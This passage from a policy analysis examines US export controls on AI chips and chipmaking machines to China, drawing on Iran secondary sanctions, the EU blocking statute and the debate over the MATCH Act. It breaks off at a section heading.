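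Washington has begun to control destinations as well. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the Commerce Department will require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five countries, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Such firms might qualify for the exception if the Commerce Department considers only where a company is headquartered.

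Follower states also prosecute violations. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over the alleged illegal sale of 130 Nvidia B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The prosecutors described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the central figure. With eight processors per server, the case involves about a thousand chips, a tiny part of the estimated total. But it was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports, and it came from Taiwan, where many of the servers are made.

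Attention has since turned to Nvidia itself. Dent (2026) writes in *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* that American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in the company's checks on its customers. In November, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers after receiving evidence of diversion (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling*, 2026). The same day, Nvidia's board announced a new committee on national security.

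Bapat and Kwon's model only partly explains this record. Nvidia has few foreign rivals for its best chips, and Huawei cannot get enough memory to make replacements, so Nvidia would lose little market share if Washington policed sales in Southeast Asia. Under the model, enforcement should therefore have been strict from the start. A shortage of inspectors may explain the delay. Officials may also have hesitated to slow Nvidia's legitimate sales across a whole region to stop a minority of buyers.

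### Chips that never enter China

A Chinese company can also rent American chips in a data centre abroad. Washington caps the number of H200s that Nvidia may ship to China, but *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) points out that no such cap applies to customers who use chips remotely, even when the chips are Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. There is no reliable public figure for how much computing power Chinese companies rent this way. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total, including remote use, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It attributes most of the total to Chinese companies' own chips and to remote use, and a smaller part to smuggling.

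Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the export controls depend on capabilities they do not provide. Officials must be able to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, detect diversion through third countries and stop restricted customers from renting equivalent computing power. Cloud companies already keep billing records that could help stop such rentals, and Ansari thinks identity checks on large customers are feasible in the near term.

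Renting chips resembles a legal allied sale more than smuggling, so the remedy is again a rule that several governments share. A rental has one advantage for Washington over a diverted chip, since the cloud company can end it at once, though the customer keeps whatever it has already trained.

### Why machines are harder to divert

Governments can track lithography machines more easily than chips. Nvidia sells millions of chips a year, while ASML sells about a hundred immersion lithography machines, each at least the size of a bus. A chip also works as soon as its new owner plugs in the server, whereas a lithography machine depends on its maker's engineers, so the maker normally knows where it is and whether it is running.

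Diverting such a machine therefore usually requires the maker's help. Toshiba Machine deceived its own government in the 1980s, but ASML has far more to lose because it depends on American parts and on customers who need American approval for much of what they do.

These differences suggest which controls will go on denying China something.

| Controlled good | Who makes it | Needs the maker after delivery? | Likeliest gap | Expected result |
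|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML alone | Constantly | A change of policy in The Hague or Washington | Lasts longest |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, and Nikon on a small scale | Constantly | Sales and servicing that allies still allow | Lasts while the allies agree |
| Etching and deposition machines | Firms in several countries | Regularly | Legal sales by an ally's firms | Depends on matching rules |
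| AI chips | Mostly American designers, with factories in Taiwan | Hardly at all | Diversion and remote use | Leaks from the start |

The evidence so far fits this order. China has no EUV machines, it bought its immersion machines legally before the bans, and it has probably obtained hundreds of thousands of H100 equivalents in violation of American law. The comparison makes the EUV control look slightly more effective than it was, because the Dutch government blocked the machines before China had built any factory around them.

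Leaked machines would do more lasting harm than leaked chips, but only if somebody maintained the machines. If a fifth of China's immersion machines failed each year without the maker's help, about half would still be running after three years and a third after five. The need for maintenance is the feature that makes these machines easiest to control, but the coalition uses it least because Japan and the Netherlands have not matched the American servicing ban.

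## When allies are forced: Iran sanctions and the EU blocking statute

Washington could try to impose a servicing ban on Japanese and Dutch toolmakers by threatening the companies directly. It threatened European companies in this way in 2018, when President Trump left the nuclear deal with Iran and the European Union stayed in. Most large European companies pulled out of Iran within about a year, although their governments wanted them to stay and an EU law forbade them from leaving to comply with the US sanctions.

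### From a contract in Iran to an account in New York

Primary sanctions apply to American people and companies and to payments that pass through the United States. Secondary sanctions penalize third-country firms for dealing with the target, even when the deal has no American connection.

Suppose a German firm sells pumps to an Iranian refinery for €5 million. The pumps contain no American parts, the price is in euros and the sale is legal in Germany. The refinery's bank sends the money to the pump maker's bank in Frankfurt. The Frankfurt bank also has a correspondent account at an American bank in New York, which it uses to make dollar payments for all its customers. If the Frankfurt bank knowingly handles a significant payment from an Iranian bank on the American sanctions list, the US Treasury can make the New York bank close that account. The Frankfurt bank might earn €25,000 on the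 pump payment, but without the account it could no longer serve customers who trade in dollars. It therefore refuses the payment before Washington has penalised anyone, and the pump maker gives up the contract because it can't get paid.

In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through New York for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, and it lost the right to clear some dollar payments for a year. That case concerned primary sanctions, but it made European banks wary of any business with Iran.

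### A compromise in 1998 and joint pressure in 2012

The dispute began with two American laws passed in 1996. The Helms-Burton Act let Americans sue foreign companies that used property Cuba had confiscated from them. The Iran and Libya Sanctions Act threatened sanctions against foreign companies that invested heavily in either country's oil and gas. The EU complained to the World Trade Organization and adopted its blocking statute that November.

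In September 1997 the French oil company Total, with Russian and Malaysian partners, signed a $2 billion contract to develop Iran's South Pars gas field. Washington had to penalise the companies or back down. In May 1998 President Clinton waived the penalties for the project and promised to keep suspending the Cuba lawsuits, while the EU promised closer cooperation against terrorism and weapons proliferation. The suspension lasted until 2019, when Trump let the lawsuits begin.

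By 2012 the allies agreed on Iran because they all feared that it was working towards a nuclear weapon. A new American law threatened foreign banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, and the EU banned Iranian oil from July, though it had been buying roughly a fifth of Iran's oil exports. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and most of the sanctions ended in January 2016.

In May 2018 Trump withdrew from that deal and announced the sanctions would return. France, Germany, Britain and the EU asked Washington to exempt their companies, and it refused. Eurostat's figures for trade in goods, rounded and in billions of euros, show the effect.

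| Year | EU exports to Iran | EU imports from Iran | Total | EU policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 10.5 | 17.3 | 27.8 | Limited sanctions |
| 2013 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 6.2 | Joint sanctions with Washington |
| 2017 | 10.8 | 10.1 | 20.9 | Encouraged trade |
| 2019 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 5.1 | Encouraged trade |

Europe's trade with Iran was slightly lower in 2019, when European governments opposed the American sanctions, than in 2013, when they were enforcing their own. Iran's recession after 2018 explains some of the fall in European exports, but it can't explain the fall in imports, which were mostly oil. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* dates the end of European oil purchases to May 2019, when Washington cancelled the last waivers for buyers.

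Total had signed another South Pars contract in 2017, but this time it got no waiver and left. It explained in May 2018 that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing, that Americans held over 30 percent of its shares and that it had spent less than €40 million on the project. Even the EU's lender, the European Investment Bank, resisted a request from Brussels to finance business in Iran, because it raised much of its money in dollars from investors.

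Total's two contracts were for the same gas field and European objections were the same, but the US penalties had changed. The 1996 act targeted investors in energy, while the 2012 laws reached the banks that every other business depends on. Clinton had also wanted to avoid a trade war, whereas Trump put tariffs on European steel within weeks of leaving the Iran deal.

### What the blocking statute does

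The EU's blocking statute, *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), applies only to the foreign laws listed in its annex. The EU added the renewed Iran sanctions to that list with effect from 7 August 2018, the day the first of them came back into force. The statute binds companies incorporated in the EU, including European subsidiaries of American companies, as well as EU residents and others working within the Union.

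Article 5 of the EU blocking statute forbids EU individuals and companies to comply with the foreign laws the statute lists, whether directly, through a subsidiary or "by deliberate omission". Article 4 makes foreign judgments that enforce those laws void in the EU. Anyone whose business the laws affect must tell the European Commission within 30 days.

Article 6 lets a company recover its losses from whoever caused them, if necessary by having a court seize and sell that party's assets in Europe. This helps with the Cuban lawsuits, because a European hotel chain that loses in Miami can sue the winner in Europe. It does little against the Iran sanctions, because the US government usually causes the loss and can claim immunity from European courts.

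A company can also ask the European Commission for permission to comply with US sanctions. It has to show that not complying would seriously damage its own interests or those of the EU, and the Commission decides after consulting a committee of member states. The Commission's *What is the blocking statute?* describes such permission as an exception for specific and well-justified cases.

The member states set the fines, which in Germany go no higher than €500,000. Lisa Martin's condition for an ally under threat also works for a company if it includes this fine. Let $T$ be what the company would lose if Washington penalised it, $q$ the chance of that, and $G$ its profit in Iran. Let $F$ be the European fine for obeying and $p$ the chance of having to pay it. The company leaves Iran if

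$$q \cdot T > G + p \cdot F$$

A company that earns €20 million in Iran and has €500 million at stake in America leaves Iran if it thinks the chance of an American penalty is above 4 percent. If it were certain to pay Germany's maximum fine for leaving, that threshold would rise only to 4.1 percent. At a 10 percent chance of an American penalty, the expected fine would have to exceed €30 million to keep the company in Iran. Few governments would want to impose such a fine on one of their own employers because of a threat from abroad.

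### Bank Melli against Telekom

The statute's main test in court was a dispute over phone and internet contracts. Telekom Deutschland, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, supplied these services to the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian state bank. In 2018, after the United States put Bank Melli back on its sanctions list, Telekom ended all the contracts early without giving reasons. The bank sued, and a court in Hamburg asked the EU's highest court how to interpret Article 5.

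According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), the ban applies even if no American official has ordered a company to comply, because fear of US law is enough to make companies obey. A company may still end a contract without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests on its face that the company was complying with US sanctions, it has to prove that it was not. The judges shifted the burden of proof because an Iranian customer has no way to find out why a German company ended its contract.

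However, the judges ruled that a court may restore the contract only if this does not cause the company disproportionate economic loss. The court must weigh how likely and how large the loss is. It should also consider whether the company had asked the Commission for an exemption, which Telekom apparently had not. Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021) notes that the judges left the decision on Telekom to the Hamburg court.

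Deutsche Telekom earned about half its turnover in the United States. Under this test, the more a company could lose there, the better its excuse for complying with US sanctions, so the statute protects Iranian customers least when the company dropping them depends heavily on the American market. The ruling has more force against a company with little American business that drops an Iranian customer out of caution.

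Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, argues in *Defending Justice* (2025) that authorities have made little use of the statute and that member states apply it differently. The EU has also been slow to extend it. The United States put the International Criminal Court in The Hague on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026, and Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to activate the statute before a temporary American licence expired. When reporters asked about this on 4 December, the EU's justice commissioner gave no clear answer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

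### One transaction in four years

European governments also tried to replace the banks. In January 2019 France, Germany and Britain set up INSTEX, a company that would let Europeans trade with Iran without sending money across borders. If one European company bought Iranian pistachios and another sold medicine to Iran, the pistachio buyer would pay the medicine seller. A sister company in Tehran would arrange for the Iranian medicine importer to pay the pistachio exporter.

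INSTEX completed one transaction, a sale of about €500,000 of blood treatment medication in March 2020. Its ten shareholder governments, the Netherlands among them, closed it in March 2023. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Joint statement by Germany, France and the United Kingdom (E3) on INSTEX* (2023) blames Iran for blocking further deals for political reasons. An Iranian spokesman replied that the Europeans had never put money or long-term credit into the channel, the Financial Tribune reported.

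The trade figures partly support the Iranian complaint. Matching payments requires trade in both directions, and by 2019 Iran was selling the EU only €0.7 billion of goods while buying €4.4 billion. Even if every trader had used INSTEX, it could have settled only about a sixth of Europe's exports without credit. But the imbalance doesn't explain why Iran agreed to only one deal when there was room for hundreds. In any case, INSTEX barely challenged Washington, because it concentrated on humanitarian goods, which American sanctions largely exempt.

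### The allies return

Washington lost the Europeans' help by overriding them. In August 2020 it tried to restore United Nations sanctions on Iran through snapback, a procedure in the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members, including Britain, France and Germany, replied that a country that had left the deal could not use the procedure.

Five years later the three European governments started the procedure themselves, and the UN sanctions returned on 27 September 2025. The G7 foreign ministers welcomed their return, which they attributed to Iran's failure to meet its obligations. The EU also restored its own measures, including a ban on Iranian oil and a freeze on the central bank's assets, according to VOV's *EU confirms reimposition of Iran sanctions*. By then the Europeans had their own reasons for sanctions, because Iran had enriched uranium close to weapons grade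 and supplied Russia with drones for its war in Ukraine.

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, American sanctions policy eased and then hardened. Washington suspended sanctions for 60 days from 22 June, after a first round of peace talks (Pamuk, Graham and Bose, *US waives Iran sanctions*, 2026). On 24 August the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told every country to cut financial ties with Iran or face penalties. He also threatened to remove anyone who launders money for Iran from the dollar system (The Straits Times, *US vows ‘economic asphyxiation’ of Iran with new sanctions*, 2026).

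When asked why he had not yet penalised Iran's main trading partners, Bessent replied, "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?", according to AsiaOne's *Trump's 'economic D-Day' threats become warnings for countries to sever financial ties* (2026). Washington can cut off a medium-sized bank with little harm to itself, but cutting off the largest Chinese banks would do great damage at home.

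On 31 August the EU welcomed the American campaign in its *Statement in context of G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors meetings* (EEAS, 2026). Bessent announced that the EU had "officially joined" the campaign. But *US claims EU joined new Iran sanctions push* (Mealha, 2026) points out that the EU had adopted no new sanctions and that the blocking statute still in principle forbids European companies from complying with the American ones. This conflict matters less than it did in 2018, because a company that refuses Iranian oil is now obeying EU law.

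### Would the same pressure work on ASML?

Total left Iran because losing access to the American financial system would have hurt it more than losing its Iranian business. ASML depends on American parts much as a bank depends on dollars, so it too would lose more by defying American export controls than by giving up the restricted sales to China.

A threat's credibility matters more than its size. If Washington had shut Total out, Americans could have bought oil and gas from other companies, whereas shutting out ASML would also hurt American chipmakers. But Washington has used smaller penalties before. It fined BNP Paribas and suspended part of its dollar business rather than expelling it from the dollar system. ASML has plants in California and Connecticut, and the threat of a large fine, or of a ban on American parts for machines bound for China, would be more credible than the threat of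 a complete cut-off.

The Dutch government can block ASML's exports by refusing a licence, a power that no European government had over Total. But if it wants to allow a sale that Washington forbids, a licence only makes the sale legal in the Netherlands, just as Total's contract was already legal in France. The government could try refusing licences for machines that American factories need, but it would then be making a threat of its own, and ASML would lose the sales.

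The EU's exports to Iran in 2017 were worth about 0.07 percent of its national income and were spread over 28 countries. ASML's sales to China are a similar sum, but they are concentrated in one small country, the Netherlands. The Dutch government therefore has a much stronger reason to resist the chip controls, while most other EU governments have little at stake.

After 2018 Washington overrode its allies and cut Iran's official oil sales at least as deeply as the coalition had after 2012, but it got no new nuclear deal, and from 2021 Iran enriched uranium far beyond the old limits. A deal did follow the joint pressure of 2012, though Washington also softened its demands and Iranians elected a president who wanted to negotiate. If forced cooperation works well for denying a target resources but poorly for winning concessions, that is encouraging for a policy of denying China chipmaking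 machines.

The sanctions reduced Iran's oil revenue only for a time, however, because China bought the oil. Before the 2026 war, Iran was again exporting about two million barrels a day. No country outside the coalition can replace ASML as a supplier the way China replaced Iran's lost buyers, so a forced embargo on ASML's machines should last longer, until Chinese toolmakers catch up.

Enforcement would be harder, because a Dutch engineer's visit to a factory in Shanghai leaves no record with a bank in New York. Washington would rely on ASML and the Dutch government to report breaches of a rule they had opposed.

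## How allies push back: the MATCH Act and Europe's countermeasures

In the summer of 2024, American officials privately told the Dutch and Japanese governments that Washington might control their toolmakers' exports itself. The MATCH Act would put that threat into American law and add a deadline. Two Republican senators, Pete Ricketts and James Risch, and two Democrats, Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer, introduced the Senate version, S. 4281, on 13 April 2026.

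### The bill, deadline by deadline

The senators wrote in the bill's opening section that a diplomatic agreement is the best way to reach common controls and that "positive incentives" could help secure one, but they named no incentives and set aside no money for them. The table applies the bill's deadlines to a hypothetical signing date of 20 December 2026.

| Time after signing | Date | What American officials must do |
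|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 December 2026 | Open talks with every supplier country |
| 60 days | 18 February 2027 | List the machines and factories the bill covers |
| 90 days | 20 March 2027 | Brief Congress on the talks and on possible incentives |
| 150 days | 19 May 2027 | Restrict American toolmakers and certify whether each ally has matched |
| 240 days, if extended | 17 August 2027 | Certify the allies that received extra time |

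Each ally would have to adopt two kinds of control. The first would bar its firms from selling or servicing specified machines almost anywhere in China. The second would bar them from supplying nearly anything, including spare parts and servicing, to advanced Chinese chip factories, Chinese toolmakers and any plant of SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT or YMTC.

The specified machines include all immersion DUV lithography machines. Many other machines would be covered if officials found that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea did not make enough of them to meet 75 percent of their own demand, at a quality that chipmakers elsewhere would accept in place of the market leader's product. Officials would base this comparison on conditions on the day the bill becomes law. Read literally, the bill would keep a machine under control even after Chinese toolmakers had learned to make it, so allied firms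 would keep losing sales even though the control no longer denied China anything.

The term "allied supplier country" covers any country outside those four that produces covered machines or their components, whether or not it is an ally. Germany would probably qualify because Zeiss makes ASML's optics, and Malaysia because Lam Research builds machines there. South Korea gets some relief because the countrywide ban exempts factories that foreign companies already own and run in China. Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Wuxi should be exempt, but a new Korean factory in China would not be.

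On day 150 the secretaries of commerce and state must certify, for each country, either that it has put the controls into effect or that it has not, diplomacy has run its course and further delay would harm American security. In the second case the Commerce Department must claim authority over that country's machines. It can control the machines themselves, restrict the American parts that go into them, or do both. Any amount of American content is enough for the claim, which also covers any machine containing a chip presumably designed or made with American technology.

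The bill allows one extension of up to 90 days if the secretaries of defense and energy agree and the ally is already taking "concrete, verifiable steps". Allies might need the extra time, because after the understanding of 27 January 2023, Japan took 177 days to bring its controls into force and the Netherlands took 217. At that pace, both would miss the 150-day deadline but meet the extended one, even if they accepted Washington's terms on the day of signing. But the delay in 2023 was mostly political. In September 2024, by contrast, the Dutch government published its licence requirement for two older immersion models one day before it took effect.

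An ally that adopts matching controls late is not guaranteed relief from the American ones. The Secretary of Commerce "may" remove the American controls once an ally has adopted its own, but must restore them within 60 days if officials find that the ally has materially weakened its rules. Because removal is optional while restoration is mandatory, the wording is badly suited to an ally that already doubts American promises.

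The threat also has a weakness, because the American controls on an ally's firms do not start automatically on day 150. They start only after the secretaries certify that diplomacy has failed. A president who wanted to avoid a fight with The Hague could have the secretaries keep talking past the deadline, though that would break the law's timetable. So if Sjoerdsma, the Dutch trade minister, asks the administration not to enforce the act, it would have a way to agree.

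### The House version and the defence bill

The House sponsors' April 2026 draft dropped cryogenic etch tools, which the Senate version covers, and softened the limits on servicing. Congressional leaders had not released the final text by 4 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the final text keeps the 150-day period and that negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement to get American permission.

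That may be a smaller concession than it sounds. The Senate version also required licences, but it ordered officials to refuse them. If the final text keeps that order, ASML gains nothing. If it leaves officials free to decide, ASML might keep much of its servicing income, and an American administration could bargain over the licences in talks with Beijing.

The House passed its defence bill on 22 July, as Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) reports. House and Senate leaders later agreed to add the MATCH Act and two other export control bills to the final package. They still needed the agreement of Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, where the MATCH Act had been waiting since April, and he gave it on 3 December. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was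 the first time he had signalled support for the measures.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. According to Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026), a vote is expected in mid-December, and the MATCH Act is almost certain to pass as long as it stays attached to the bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argues that President Trump would have to sign, because he wants higher defence spending and money for the war with Iran.

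The greater risk for the sponsors is that leaders remove the MATCH Act before the vote. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass, which would still allow one to be dropped.

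The two companion bills matter to allies because they restrict American firms. The AI Overwatch Act would bar Nvidia from selling its Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, limit Chinese use of such chips in foreign data centres, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require Nvidia and its competitors to track chips they ship abroad. In Lisa Martin's theory, such sacrifices make a leading state's demands on its allies more credible.

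The package is a modest sacrifice, though. Washington already bars Blackwell sales to China, and Faisal notes that Nvidia has stopped selling its licensed H200s there and has told investors to expect no Chinese revenue. Nvidia would therefore mainly lose the chance of future sales, while ASML would lose orders it has today. The Blackwell ban could also end after 18 months, whereas the MATCH Act has no end date.

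### The case for the bill and the case against it

The MATCH Act's sponsors argue that China exploits gaps between the allies' rules and that American firms should be able to compete on equal terms. The argument about gaps is a good one for lithography. An immersion machine that a Chinese factory buys to make washing-machine chips can also print 7-nanometre processors through repeated exposures. If the rules depend on the buyer, the exporter and its government have to know what each factory makes and trust it not to switch products, which a countrywide ban makes unnecessary.

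The fairness argument applies to Tokyo Electron but hardly to ASML, which has no American rival. The bill could even leave American toolmakers worse off for a time, because their restrictions begin by day 150 whether or not the allies are ready. If Japan received the full extension, Tokyo Electron could sell equipment for another three months that Lam Research could not.

The Dutch government rejected the MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The government also says the Netherlands has some of the strictest export controls in Europe, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten argued in Paris that existing agreements are enough to address the security concerns.

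Its other strong objection is that a countrywide ban would reach too far. Chipmakers use immersion machines for many ordinary products, including 28-nanometre chips for cars and phones, and the ban would stop sales for those uses in order to keep the same machines from making AI processors. The sponsors can reply that nobody can reliably separate the two uses from outside. The engineers who service the machines are best placed to do so, since they see which factory has them and how it runs them. A servicing ban would end their visits, so the allies would know less about what China makes with the machines it still has.

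### Responses from June to December

Dutch ministers at first tried quiet diplomacy. By 24 June they were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) described Sjoerdsma as irritated after meeting his American counterpart. On 18 November Stanciuc reported that the Dutch government had told Politico the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners.

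In the parliamentary debate of 26 November, the Dutch government gave one of its strongest warnings yet about the bill, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026). Sjoerdsma told members that the bill also harmed the interests of other European countries, and that the government would keep trying to persuade Washington together with the EU, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). Members then backed their motion against the bill.

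France joined two days later. Its junior trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said that all the EU's instruments "remain available" but that France would not react impulsively, as Nieuws.nl's *Frankrijk deelt Nederlandse zorgen over de Match Act* (2026) reports. On 30 November the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should consult and agree on export controls rather than have one ally impose its own.

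On 2 December Jetten stood beside President Macron in Paris and called the bill "extremely unwise". Macron said that Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, though he did not name the United States (Reuters, *Dutch PM calls proposed US curbs on chipmaking exports to China*, 2026). Jetten planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami later that month.

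Japan has not campaigned publicly against the bill as the Dutch have, although it would apply to Tokyo Electron too. Japan may have less to lose from the current text. Removing the etch tools spared a market that Tokyo Electron shares with Lam Research, and Nikon sells few immersion machines. Japan was also asking Washington for help with Chinese mineral restrictions that autumn, which gave it a reason to avoid a dispute. It may also be opposing the bill privately.

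### How the Anti-Coercion Instrument works

Forissier did not say which European instruments he meant. The most powerful is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, an EU regulation in force since December 2023. The European Commission proposed it two years earlier, while China was blocking Lithuanian goods because Lithuania had let Taiwan open an office under its own name. Existing EU law offered little protection against that kind of pressure, and World Trade Organization cases take years.

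Under the regulation, economic coercion occurs when a foreign government applies or threatens a measure affecting trade or investment to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular policy. The measure must also interfere with a legitimate sovereign choice. The procedure has four steps.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Examine the foreign measure | European Commission | Up to 4 months |
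| Declare that it is coercion | Ministers of the member states, by qualified majority | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Negotiate, then judge whether a response is needed | European Commission | Up to 6 months |
| Adopt countermeasures | European Commission, after a vote in a committee of member states | In force within about 3 months |

A qualified majority requires 55 percent of the member states, currently 15 of 27, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. No single country has a veto, which is the main difference from EU foreign policy sanctions, but a few large countries can block a decision. Germany, Italy and Poland together have about 40 percent of the population, more than the 35 percent needed for a blocking minority. They would still need a fourth country, because EU rules require at least four states to block.

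Possible countermeasures include tariffs, limits on imports and exports, exclusion from public contracts, and restrictions on services, investment and intellectual property rights. The Commission could, for example, bar American companies from some government tenders. Countermeasures may not exceed what is proportionate to the harm to the EU.

The EU did not use the regulation against American tariffs in 2025. Macron called for its use during the Greenland dispute of January 2026, but Trump withdrew his tariff threat before the EU had to decide.

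### Could European law stop the MATCH Act?

The MATCH Act fits the definition of coercion unusually well because it would specify which controls allied governments must adopt, by what date, and what Washington will do if they refuse. A government trying to prove coercion normally has to infer what the other side wants. Beijing, for example, never formally admitted that it was punishing Lithuania.

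Washington would have two answers, because the Commission and the ministers must consider whether the foreign government is acting on a concern that other countries recognise as legitimate, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The Netherlands has itself restricted ASML for reasons of public security, so it can hardly call the concern baseless. The bill's 150 days of compulsory diplomacy would be evidence of good faith. These points give a hesitant government in Berlin or Rome a respectable reason to vote no, even though they do not clear the act under the regulation.

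Timing is a bigger obstacle. If every step took the maximum time normally allowed, countermeasures would take effect about 15 months after the Commission began its examination. If it began on 1 January 2027, they would take effect around the start of April 2028, but the American controls could be in force by summer 2027. The EU can move faster if its members agree. It could also begin before Washington acts, because the regulation covers threats.

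The size limit weakens the deterrent further. JP Morgan's estimate implies a loss for ASML of about €4.5 billion a year. A response of equal size would cover about 1.3 percent of the roughly €335 billion of goods that the EU imported from the United States in 2024. Congress is unlikely to abandon a security law over that amount if it is spread across the American economy. The Commission would do better to concentrate the response on a few companies or states with influential senators. The EU could make a far more serious threat by withholding lithography machines from American factories, but ASML would suffer the largest immediate loss.

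The EU blocking statute would be even less useful. The Commission could add the MATCH Act to the statute's list, which would ban ASML from complying with American controls. But ASML depends so heavily on American parts and customers that it would have a strong claim to an exemption. The statute also does not bind ASML's suppliers in the United States. If Washington restricted the American parts in machines bound for China, ASML would not receive those parts and so could not defy the controls.

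If The Hague adopted matching controls to avoid the American ones, the statute would have nothing to forbid, since ASML would be obeying Dutch law. A declaration of coercion would also be awkward, because the Dutch would have to argue that they had not freely chosen their own policy. European law is therefore most useful before an ally gives in, when it can give Congress a reason to soften the MATCH Act.

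### Building machines without American parts

A toolmaker can also try to escape American authority by replacing its American parts. Under the general 25 percent rule, this can work gradually. In the earlier example, an €18 million American laser makes up 30 percent of the value of a €60 million machine. If the firm buys the laser elsewhere and keeps €1 million of other controlled American parts, the American share falls to under 2 percent, and that rule no longer applies to the machine.

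Under a zero threshold, the same effort to replace American parts does not change the machine's legal status, because the remaining €1 million of American parts still brings it under American control. The firm's practical position does improve, since Washington can no longer stop production by cutting off the supply of lasers. For immersion machines, the Japanese company Gigaphoton already makes the same kind of light source as ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. EUV light sources have no comparable second supplier.

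Whether replacement pays depends on the law as well as the engineering. Let $p$ be the chance that Washington restricts the sales, $g$ the chance that replacing American parts would really free them, $n$ the number of years the market would last, $L$ the yearly profit and $K$ the cost of the redesign. The firm replaces the parts if

$$p \cdot g \cdot n \cdot L > K$$

Suppose the sales earn €2.5 billion a year and would last eight years before Chinese toolmakers took over the market. Suppose also that the redesign costs €5 billion. If the redesign is certain to free the sales, it pays once the chance of restriction exceeds 25 percent. If its chance of freeing them, $g$, is only one in five, it never pays, even when the restriction is certain. A zero threshold lowers $g$, and so does the chance that the Dutch government would itself forbid the sale. This suggests that ASML will not rebuild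 its existing machines to keep Chinese customers. A firm designing a new machine faces a much smaller cost, $K$, because it has to choose its suppliers anyway.

Satellites offer a precedent. An act of Congress put commercial satellites under American arms export rules in 1999, and those rules apply to a foreign satellite with even one listed American part. The French-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space developed a model advertised as free of such parts, and a Chinese rocket launched one in 2007. In 2013 the American supplier Aeroflex settled charges that it had misclassified components, some of which had ended up in those satellites, and Thales Alenia stopped offering the model. By then American manufacturers had complained for years about lost sales, and Congress had passed a defence bill that let officials relax the rules, though not for China.

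Both sides can draw on this history. A zero threshold did push a foreign company to design around American suppliers, and those suppliers lost business with customers who had nothing to do with China. But removing every American part was harder than the company expected and took most of a decade. A lithography machine has far more parts than a satellite, and almost every electronic part contains a chip that Washington could claim jurisdiction over.

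### European chip policy

European governments also want to depend less on American technology. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aimed to raise Europe's share of world chip production to 20 percent by 2030, with €43 billion of public and private money. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors judged that the EU was very unlikely to reach this target, and cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 percent. More factories in Europe would give ASML customers closer to home, but its machines would still need lasers from San Diego.

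The summit that Jetten and Macron opened on 2 December was meant to produce new investment projects, Dagblad010 reports. Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens had founded the Tech Creators Coalition, the group behind the summit. These companies buy a lot of technology, so they could give a European supplier the early orders it needs. They planned the coalition around Europe's general dependence on foreign technology, and the dispute over ASML explains only part of its appeal.

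Every use of a chokepoint encourages others to build around it, but the time they need varies widely. Japan still lacked dysprosium 16 years after China first cut it off, while European carmakers got around the Nexperia shortage in about three months. A state can use a chokepoint many times if the alternative takes 15 years to build, but perhaps only once if it takes three months. American control over EUV light sources is closer to the rare-earth case. Control over immersion light sources is closer to the Nexperia case because another supplier already exists. The MATCH Act would put at risk some of the leverage that Washington could most easily lose.

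### Can a threat replace an agreement?

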